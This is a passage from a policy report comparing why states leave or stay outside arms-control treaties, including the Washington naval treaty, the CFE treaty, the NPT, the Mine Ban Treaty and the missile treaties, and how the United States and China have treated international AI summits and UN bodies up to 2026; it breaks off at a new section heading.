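The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning asked for modest changes that spring, but he lost office in May without getting them. Germany then boycotted the conference. On 11 December 1932 the United States, Britain, France and Italy agreed with Germany that it should have equality of rights "in a system which would provide security for all nations", and Germany returned to the talks.

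Hitler became chancellor seven weeks later. Within days he told his generals privately that he intended to rearm. In October 1933, Britain presented a plan under which Germany would spend about four years under supervision before the other powers disarmed to its level. On 14 October Germany announced that it was leaving the conference and the League of Nations. This report counts that as withdrawing from the League but refusing to join the arms treaty, which was still under negotiation. Germany was still legally bound by the limits in the Versailles treaty.

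The other powers did almost nothing about Germany's exit. The Nazi government claimed that 95% of voters approved the decision in a November referendum. In March 1935 Germany openly introduced conscription, in breach of Versailles. Three months later Britain signed an agreement allowing Germany a navy 35% the size of its own. Leaving therefore served Germany well in the short run, although Hitler's policy ended in the country's destruction.

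Concessions to an aggrieved power can help when its government wants better terms. The promise of equality brought Germany back to the conference in December 1932, when it had such a government. The promise failed with a later government that wanted to rearm whatever the terms were. The naval agreement supports this distinction, because a leader who cared mainly about equal rank would hardly have volunteered for a fleet 35% the size of Britain's.

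The concession also came late, and it was still only a principle when Germany left. The October plan delayed the concession's practical benefits by four years, which gave Hitler a plausible excuse to leave. Brüning might have stayed in office if he had returned with a real success in the spring of 1932, but the Depression was also destroying his support. Nobody can tell from this case whether an earlier concession would have kept Germany in.

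### Russia and conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, set equal limits for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Each side could have 20,000 tanks and fixed numbers of artillery pieces, armoured vehicles, aircraft and helicopters. Lower limits applied to Europe's northern and southern flanks, which included the areas around St Petersburg and the North Caucasus. These lower limits were meant to stop the Soviet Union from moving the forces it was withdrawing from central Europe to the borders of Norway and Turkey.

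The terms were soon equal only on paper, because the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union both dissolved in 1991. Russia inherited flank limits that restricted where it could put troops inside its own borders, and it complained that almost no other member faced such a restriction. It asked for a change in 1993. The demand became urgent at the end of 1994, when Russia went to war in Chechnya, in the North Caucasus, and its forces there exceeded the limits. In 1996 the members agreed to shrink the flank zone and give Russia more time to comply.

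NATO's expansion created a larger problem, because former Warsaw Pact members were joining the other bloc. At a summit in November 1999, the treaty's members signed a revised version that replaced the limits for blocs with limits for individual countries. Russia ratified it in 2004, but NATO members refused to do so until Russia removed its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the summit. The original treaty stayed in force as a result. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which border Russia, joined NATO in 2004 without belonging to the treaty, so it didn't limit the forces NATO could place there.

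In 2007 Russia added American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic to its complaints. An emergency conference in June failed, and that December Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped accepting inspections and sharing data on its forces. The treaty allowed members to leave with 150 days' notice but had no clause for suspension, so the legal basis for the suspension was doubtful. NATO members continued to send Russia their own data until 2011, hoping to bring it back.

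Russia formally withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023, 21 months after it invaded Ukraine. NATO members suspended it the same day. The withdrawal changed little, because Russia had been outside the treaty in practice for sixteen years. Someone who counted only formal exits would date the break to 2023 and might blame the war in Ukraine, but the agreement had already failed over the unratified revision.

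Of these states, Russia had the strongest case that reform had failed. It got one revision in 1996 and signed another, but its partners then kept the second from taking effect. The partners also had a grievance, because Russia had not kept its promise on Moldova, so each side could truthfully say it was waiting for the other.

Suspension gave Russia more freedom and secrecy, but the gains are hard to measure. Its total forces in Europe were below the treaty's overall limits in 2007, so it did not need to leave to build a bigger army. Suspension also eventually led to Russia losing the right to inspect NATO's forces.

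### North Korea: leaving under inspection

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 as a state without nuclear weapons and allowed inspections from 1992. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites that it suspected held nuclear waste. North Korea said the sites were military and accused agency officials of acting for the United States.

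On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, citing this alleged bias and a US-South Korean military exercise. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme, and in return the United States agreed to organise the supply of two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year.

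This arrangement collapsed in late 2002. The United States said North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

North Korea's charge of bias was convenient, because it came after the inspectors had found a discrepancy. The International Atomic Energy Agency had relied partly on American satellite images, so North Korea was right about where some of the evidence came from, but this didn't make the evidence false. North Korea's fear of the United States was probably more genuine than its complaint about procedure.

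North Korea also gained from threatening to leave in 1993–94, when it won the promise of reactors and oil without any change to the treaty. Leaving in 2003 did it more harm, bringing isolation and, after its first nuclear test, years of sanctions. But the government survived and now has nuclear weapons. Most governments would consider that a terrible trade, though a regime that puts its own survival first may not.

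### Iran: threatening to leave

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 as a state without nuclear weapons. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared it in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. Iranian officials accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of helping to prepare the attack with a biased report.

During that war, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. Of the 223 members present, 221 voted in favour, according to a report by Iran's Mehr news agency carried by Al-Manar, a Lebanese channel close to Hezbollah. The law set conditions for resuming cooperation, including safety for nuclear sites and scientists and respect for Iran's claimed right to enrich uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and Iranian lawmakers have since registered at least ten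 bills to leave the treaty.

One Iranian lawmaker said that membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had achieved nothing important and had given enemies a way into the country. This is partly a complaint that Iran was denied the treaty's benefits. Lawmakers also accuse the inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency of bias. The agency had good grounds for its questions, since Iran had never fully explained uranium traces at undeclared sites and had enriched uranium to 60%, far beyond what a normal power station needs. But Iran can fairly point out that inspections did not protect its facilities from attack. Israel, which never joined the treaty, faces no comparable inspections.

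By late November 2026, Iran was still a member and had not announced that it was leaving. The pressure had grown since September:

- On 20 September, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that lawmakers had submitted a bill to the body that runs parliament's business.
- On 4 October, a member of that body said parliament would examine withdrawal. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* adds that the foreign ministry promised to follow the treaty for as long as Iran stayed in it.
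- On 15 November, Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) quoted a senior lawmaker who questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks.
- On about 23 November, the head of parliament's security commission said it could pass a law quickly once the state's leaders decided to leave, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

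The last statement shows that lawmakers can prepare a withdrawal, but the leadership has to order it. The promise to follow the treaty is also hard to reconcile with the law suspending cooperation, because accepting inspections is one of Iran's main duties under the treaty.

Iran has reasons to keep threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty without actually leaving. A threat may help it in negotiations with the United States, as it helped North Korea in 1993. Formal notice of withdrawal would start a three-month period in which Iran's enemies might attack again, and it would make Iran's denial that it wants a bomb harder to believe. These reasons may weaken if Iran's leaders conclude that membership brings inspections but no protection.

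### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was the complaint sincere? | Had power shifted? | Did others offer reform? | Did exit pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1934–36 | Yes for much of the navy, though officials also used it as cover | Yes. Japan had expanded in Asia, but the United States was starting to build | Yes in 1930, but they refused parity in 1934 | No |
| Germany, 1933 | Yes for many Germans, but a pretext for Hitler | Not yet. Germany was still weak | Equality in principle, with a long delay in practice | At first, then disastrously not |
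| Russia, 2007–23 | Largely | Yes, in NATO's favour | Yes in 1996, but NATO members never ratified the 1999 revision | Unclear |
| North Korea, 1993–2003 | Doubtful on bias, more credible on security | Yes, against it, after the Soviet Union collapsed | No change to the treaty, but a separate deal in 1994 | Yes for its rulers, at a heavy cost to the country |
| Iran, to November 2026 | Mixed | Yes, against it, after the attacks | No change to the treaty, but talks with the United States | Has not left |

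Every complaint in the table had some factual basis, so knowing that a complaint had merit would not have helped much to predict the state's exit. Changes in government would have helped more in Japan and Germany, where the people who most resented the agreement took control shortly before the exit. They would not have helped predict North Korea's exit, because the same family ruled throughout.

The table also makes grievance look more important than it is, because it was compiled from exits and so leaves out states that felt aggrieved but stayed. Under the Washington naval treaty, France and Italy each had little more than half of Japan's tonnage, and France resented its share bitterly. Both refused the main limits in the 1930 London treaty, yet neither joined Japan in ending the Washington treaty. Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria lived under limits much like Germany's but did not follow Germany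 out of the conference in 1933. Ukraine, like Russia, wanted relief from the flank limits, but it did not join Russia in suspending the European treaty in 2007.

The NPT shows how misleading it can be to study only the states that leave. The Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 member states, nearly all of them in the treaty, and it regularly complains that the nuclear powers have not disarmed as they promised. Only one member, North Korea, has ever announced that it was leaving. A study of that exit alone would link grievance to leaving but miss the more than 99% of aggrieved states that stayed.

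That low rate doesn't apply directly to the United States or China, since most of the countries it covers could not build a nuclear weapon even if they left. A great power has better alternatives and may leave without a grievance. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 mainly because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited.

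## What happens to an agreement when a major power is left outside it?

A state outside an agreement can weaken it by refusing the members' rules, waiting for better terms or building a rival body. Members may also decide that staying is too risky while that state is free of the rules. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it said it wanted missile defences because of countries such as North Korea, which had never belonged to the treaty.

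### The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That June Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed that an international authority take over all atomic work with military uses and that the United States eventually hand over its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the plan to an earlier report for the State Department that J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts drafted.

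Baruch made the plan much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, explains that the earlier report left out penalties so as not to suggest mistrust. Baruch insisted on certain punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the plan with little to lose. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time, saying that the Soviet Union could bargain only with American ignorance of its research and its uranium, and that the plan required it to reveal both first.

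The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. A Soviet physicist advising the delegation predicted that any controlling body would really be American, since the United States and its allies dominated the UN. In this report's terms, the Soviet Union called the plan both biased and closed, and both charges had some merit. Its own proposal was just as lopsided. It required the destruction of all bombs within three months, left each state to punish its own violators, and kept the Security Council veto.

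In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

Fairer terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe consider its failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin had started a crash bomb programme in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because the United States had too few troops to defend Europe. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet plants to attack.

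Papers from Stalin's archive show some flexibility in the Soviet position. In November 1946 Stalin approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal, after an adviser warned that the government seemed to oppose all verification. But the Wilson Center doubts that he wanted an agreement. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

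The veto, which the two sides argued about most, may also have been the least important issue. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. Removing the clause the Soviet Union attacked most loudly would therefore have changed little.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials expected. The world's stock of atomic weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

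### France, China and India wait

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it among themselves and then invited other states to sign. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China was about a year away from its own. China called the treaty a fraud that protected the three powers' monopoly. President de Gaulle objected that it left the American and Soviet arsenals intact. President Kennedy offered France technical help to make atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle declined.

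France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Neither has ever signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but its three founders stayed in it, which counts against the idea that an unconstrained outsider drives members away. American negotiators had expected that problem and insisted on a right to withdraw, largely because they feared a Chinese test. The clause they obtained became the model for later supreme-interests clauses. China tested a bomb fourteen months after the treaty was signed, but no member used the clause. The founders could still improve their weapons by testing underground, so China's freedom to test put them at little disadvantage.

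France and China also refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, even though its terms favoured them: both had tested nuclear weapons before its cut-off date, so they could have joined as recognised nuclear powers. China nevertheless attacked the treaty as a tool of the two superpowers. France said it would behave as if it had signed.

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992 and France in August, on the same terms they had rejected 24 years earlier. By then the Cold War was over, and China wanted to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Inspectors had recently uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which made the spread of the bomb look more dangerous. The delay had done harm. In the early 1980s China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design, which the treaty would have prohibited had China been a member.

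India had not tested a nuclear weapon by the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date, so it could join only by renouncing nuclear weapons, while China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962, could keep its own. Indian governments called this discrimination, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, called it "nuclear apartheid". The complaint was accurate, but India also had an obvious military reason to stay out.

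India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear sales. They set it up outside the NPT, so France could take part even though it had not joined the treaty. In 1992 the group's members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that let inspectors into all their nuclear sites. India refused to open all its sites and tested more bombs in 1998.

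On 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from this rule. In return, India put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and promised to continue its voluntary halt to testing. It kept its bombs and stayed outside the NPT. India had won most of the treaty's commercial benefits without accepting its main obligation, although its reactors had been short of fuel during the wait. India had been making its argument about fairness for forty years, but the exemption came when the United States wanted India as a counterweight to China and pressed the other suppliers to agree.

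India's refusal to join the NPT also kept Pakistan out, because Pakistan would not give up nuclear weapons while India remained free to build them. Pakistan later asked for an exemption like India's and did not get one.

### Intelsat and its Soviet rival

The Soviet Union had better alternatives in space than in atomic diplomacy, because by the 1960s it could launch its own satellites. In August 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat to run a worldwide satellite network for telephone and television. A member's votes depended on its investment, which depended on its expected share of international telephone traffic. Comsat, the company representing the United States, started with 61% of the votes.

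Newcomers could not reduce Comsat's share below 50.6%, however many joined, so nobody could outvote it. For important decisions, it needed only another 12.5 percentage points from other members. Comsat also managed the network, and American firms won most of the contracts.

The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat, but it had so little international telephone traffic that it would have received a tiny share of the votes. In 1968 it proposed a rival, Intersputnik, which nine communist states founded in November 1971. Each had one vote, although they all depended on Soviet satellites. Intersputnik remained much smaller than Intelsat. Despite the split, the two sides cooperated in practice. From 1978, the emergency hotline between Washington and Moscow ran through an Intelsat satellite and a Soviet one.

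Intelsat's members won better terms by staying. They had accepted the 1964 terms only as a temporary arrangement, and the text required work on a permanent one by 1969. Talks opened in Washington in February 1969. Under the new agreements, which took effect in 1973, no member could have more than 40% of the votes on the board. Each member government had one vote in a separate assembly, and Comsat had to give up its management role within six years.

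Intersputnik probably played only a small part in these concessions. The Soviet proposal came shortly before the talks, but the 1964 text had already scheduled them, and most of the pressure came from Western European members. By 1971 the United States also had less to lose by giving way, because the network already existed and ran on American technology.

The Europeans pushed for changes within Intelsat while also developing an alternative to it. The United States would launch Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite, only if it did not compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition strengthened the case for an independent European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

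### How dissatisfied states create competing regimes

Intersputnik is an example of what *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) calls competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states set up a rival body, whether or not they belong to the original. States can also move an issue to a friendlier body that already exists, which the paper calls regime shifting. Rich countries did this when they moved intellectual property from a specialised UN agency to world trade talks, where they had more leverage.

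In Morse and Keohane's account, the process starts when states try to change a body from within and fail. Like Lipscy, they expect the other members to compromise if the dissatisfied states have a workable alternative. A rival body becomes possible when this compromise fails. It may fail because the other members doubt that the dissatisfied states will leave or build something else, or because someone with the power to block reform does so.

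Germany built a rival to the International Energy Agency while remaining a member. Germany, Denmark and Spain thought the agency paid too little attention to renewable energy, but its mandate and procedures were hard to change. In January 2009, despite American resistance, 75 states signed up to a new International Renewable Energy Agency. Four years later the new agency had over 100 signatories, including the United States and all but two of the older agency's other members. The older agency also became more positive about renewables.

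Powerful states also form new groups when they are unlikely to change existing rules. In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a North Korean freighter carrying missiles, but had to let it go because the law of the sea gave no grounds for seizing the cargo. The United States had never ratified the UN treaty on the law of the sea and had little prospect of amending it. In 2003 it launched the Proliferation Security Initiative with ten partners, which agreed to use their own laws to intercept such shipments. In 2004 China insisted that a related Security Council resolution not mention interceptions. By November 2012 more than 100 states had joined the initiative, but China and India had not.

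A later article, *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, argues that rival bodies can eventually improve cooperation. Founding one is expensive, so it shows that the founders' complaint is serious and can restart the bargaining. The energy agencies fit this argument fairly well, but Intersputnik fits it badly because Intelsat's reform did not bring the Soviet Union in.

Morse and Keohane describe how rivals arise but don't claim to explain when they will. They mostly studied cases in which a challenge went ahead, so their account can't show how often a threat alone is enough. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, apply their idea to China's new AI organisation.

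One of Morse and Keohane's examples shows both effects of leaving a major power outside an agreement. In the mid-1990s the only treaty on landmines was weak, and attempts to strengthen it kept failing. A coalition of states and campaigners therefore negotiated a separate treaty that completely banned anti-personnel mines, and governments signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, China and Russia opposed the ban. Going ahead without them gave the coalition a much stricter treaty, but left three major military powers free to use mines.

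### Landmines: five members leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, as Liang (2025), in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, reported. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. All five states had left within a year:

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
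| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls the five withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, although 161 members remained. All five governments said they left because of the threat from Russia. Four ministers, from Poland and the Baltic states, said regional security had "fundamentally deteriorated", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Poland, Baltics to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty*. The Brussels Times' *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty* reported that Lithuania's foreign minister called Putin's Russia the greatest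 long-term existential threat to Europe.

These governments objected mainly that a dangerous neighbour was not bound by the treaty. None argued mainly that the treaty was closed or biased, and it imposed the same duties on every member.

But Russia's absence can't be the whole cause, because Russia was already outside when all five joined. The situation changed in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and laid enormous numbers of mines there. Russian membership might not have helped much, because a government willing to invade its neighbour could also have broken a mine ban, giving the five a different reason to leave.

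Norway's choice suggests that the exits weren't inevitable. Six NATO members have a land border with Russia, which is outside the treaty, and only Norway stayed in. Its government argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines.

Leaving was also easy. The Mine Ban Treaty required only six months' notice, and the five European states withdrew at almost the same time, so none of them took all the criticism. Their most important ally had never joined. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2025, the remaining members expressed "regret", while some delegations acknowledged the security concerns of the states that were leaving. New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American states, complained that this wording was too weak. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) objected that the decision put civilians at risk for years to come.

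The military benefit is less certain. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines as members, so they could not simply take old stocks out of storage. ReliefWeb reported little public discussion of where or how the five armies would use new ones. The governments may have wanted both to obtain mines and to show Russia and their own voters that they were serious about defence. The exits were more than a gesture, though, because Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines.

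Ukraine had the strongest reason to leave but could not do so lawfully, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

### The missile treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. China was not bound by the treaty and built a large force of these missiles. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's missiles would violate the treaty if China were a member.

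Russia had complained about outsiders first, when President Putin objected in 2007 that its neighbours were acquiring missiles that Russia had given up. That October Russia and the United States jointly invited other countries to accept the same ban, but China and the other main missile powers did not. China had a reason to consider the offer biased, because most of its missiles were of the banned type, while the United States had many missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not limit.

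From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, but NATO governments supported the accusation in 2018. President Trump announced that October that the United States would leave the treaty, and mentioned both Russia and China. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

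The United States formally justified leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by citing Russia's breach, which gave it a legal ground and support from its allies. China's absence made the treaty less worth saving. President Obama had responded to the same breach with years of diplomacy, so the breach alone did not force an exit. Later US actions also suggest that China mattered. The United States tested a previously banned type of missile sixteen days after the treaty ended, and in April 2024 it sent its new Typhon launcher to the Philippines, within range of China. Since both causes were present, nobody can say whether either alone would have been enough.

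The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had a different problem, which admitting the outsiders would not have solved. The treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither country could expect to escape retaliation if it attacked first. It did not stop other states from building missiles. After North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998, the Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the treaty to allow a limited defence, and Russia refused.

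On 13 December 2001, President Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Finke records that Bush said the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Bush also argued that the Cold War confrontation behind the treaty was over.

States outside the agreement were a real reason for this withdrawal, but not the original one. Many Republicans had wanted a national missile defence since President Reagan proposed one in 1983, long before North Korea had a missile that could worry them. North Korea's rocket made the old project much easier to justify. But the system the United States then built matches the stated reason. By 2017 it had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, which might stop a small North Korean attack but could not stop a large Russian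 one.

### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted

The NPT shows that an agreement can survive unequal terms and dangerous outsiders. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and all three have nuclear weapons. Its members still extended it indefinitely, without a vote, in 1995, when its first 25 years were ending. North Korea later left and built its own nuclear weapons, but the treaty remains in force.

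One reason is that the outsiders' weapons threaten only a few members. India and Pakistan arm mainly against each other, and India also against China, so their weapons give members such as Peru or Kenya no reason to want their own.

Some members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that face a nuclear-armed outsider have the protection of an ally. South Korea is the hardest test of whether that protection keeps a member in the treaty, because North Korea's weapons threaten it directly and polls regularly find that about 70% of South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. In April 2023 the United States gave South Korea a larger role in planning for nuclear war, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty. The American promise of protection reduces what South Korea would gain by leaving, and leaving could put that promise at risk.

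Egypt has no comparable protection against Israel's weapons, so it has protested rather than left the treaty. At the 1995 conference, Arab governments demanded a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They got a resolution calling for such a zone, but it still doesn't exist, and Egypt has complained about this ever since.

Leaving the NPT is also much harder than leaving the mine ban. A state that wants nuclear weapons needs years to build them, and its enemies may attack before it finishes. Even during the Cold War, the superpowers both worked to keep other states in the treaty. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes, and the Soviet Union kept its Eastern European allies from starting them. No great power made a similar effort to keep Poland or Finland in the mine ban.

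Members also benefit from their neighbours' restraint. Argentina and Brazil long rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, and each worried about the other's nuclear work. They set up mutual inspections in 1991. Argentina then joined the treaty in 1995, and Brazil in 1998. If either left now, the other would probably reconsider its own membership.

Some dissatisfied members have created a competing treaty without leaving the NPT. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, bans the weapons for everyone. According to Finke, it has 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons. Its supporters can use it to express anger at the nuclear powers while keeping the NPT's inspections and assurances.

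The NPT's record is less reassuring than it looks, because India, Pakistan and Israel, which were especially determined to keep the option of building a bomb, never joined. The treaty also requires little restraint from its most powerful members. The United States and Russia keep thousands of warheads, so an Indian or Israeli bomb gives them no reason to withdraw.

The intermediate-range missile treaty is the closer comparison because a cap on advanced AI would also bind the leading powers themselves. Finke recommends a right to withdraw from such a cap, mainly because a non-member might catch up. He would leave that right out if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

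## How have states treated AI agreements they did not control?

Governments have not yet made a binding agreement to limit advanced AI, so no state has had the chance to leave one. Since 2023 they have endorsed or refused declarations, voted on new UN bodies and founded organisations of their own. The table sorts the main events by what the United States and China did. "Refused" means a state attended the meeting but did not endorse its text.

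| Date | Agreement or event | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | Joined | Joined |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety | Joined | Refused |
| September 2024 | Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | Joined | Refused |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Signed | Stayed outside |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused | Joined |
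| July 2025 | UNESCO | Announced that it would leave | Stayed |
| August 2025 | UN resolution on a scientific panel and dialogue | Did not block it | Joined |
| December 2025 | Pax Silica | Founded it | Stayed outside |
| January 2026 | 66 international bodies | Announced that it would leave | Not involved |
| February 2026 | Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | Refused | Refused |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the UN scientific panel | Voted against | Voted in favour |
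| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Joined | Joined |
| July 2026 | World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Stayed outside | Founded it |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue on AI | Joined | Joined |

### The summits

The British government invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although some politicians in the governing party objected. China signed the closing declaration along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The text was easy to accept. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that it balanced "enormous global opportunities" against the possibility of catastrophic harm, and finds the same pairing in many other international texts on AI.

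China took part in the summit's general declaration but not in its most practical arrangement, a second-day agreement between a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies to work together on testing new models. China also attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not endorse the ministerial statement, which 27 countries and the European Union endorsed.

A separate series of summits deals with military AI. China and the United States endorsed the first text, a general call to action, at The Hague in February 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action".

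China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint, which asked states to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi Jinping affirmed much the same principle in a meeting with President Biden, so China can't have found the idea itself unacceptable. This suggests that a state may refuse a principle in a document that others drafted and accept it in one that it negotiated itself. But the blueprint covered many other issues, so China may have objected to its other content rather than to the forum.

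At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, China was among about 60 signatories of a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for almost opposite reasons. Vice President Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Neither argued mainly that the statement was closed or biased.

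The third summit on military AI took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. This relative-gains problem arose even though the declaration was not binding.

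Later that month both powers endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which had more than 80 signatories. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. His government could still endorse the declaration because it was voluntary and committed its signatories to very little.

The American position changed more with the president than with the summits. The Biden administration endorsed the military blueprint in 2024, and the Trump administration refused its successor in 2026, although the second process was no more closed to the United States than the first. As in Japan and Germany in the 1930s, a change of government predicted behaviour better than the merits of the complaint did. This explanation fits China less well, since the same leader accepted the texts at The Hague, Bletchley and Paris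 but refused three others.

### Votes at the United Nations

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution set the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue gives governments a place to talk, but neither can make binding rules.

The United States did not block the resolution, but it objected when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

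The United States still joined the dialogue after losing that vote. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took part "at the working level" when the dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Sending an adviser instead of a minister lets a state stay involved in a body's discussions with little effort while showing that it does not consider the body very important.

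All 193 UN members had a seat in Geneva, so the dialogue is about as open as an agreement on AI can be. But a seat may give most members little influence. The panel's own report estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for the other 191 members.

Consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, or helping countries develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. If the submissions are representative, many governments worry more about lacking access to AI than about its risks, and would readily consider an organisation that promised them access.

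A government that dislikes the dialogue can wait for its mandate to expire instead of leaving, and the dialogue may end before any government leaves. The current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the scientific panel has three years.

### The American departures

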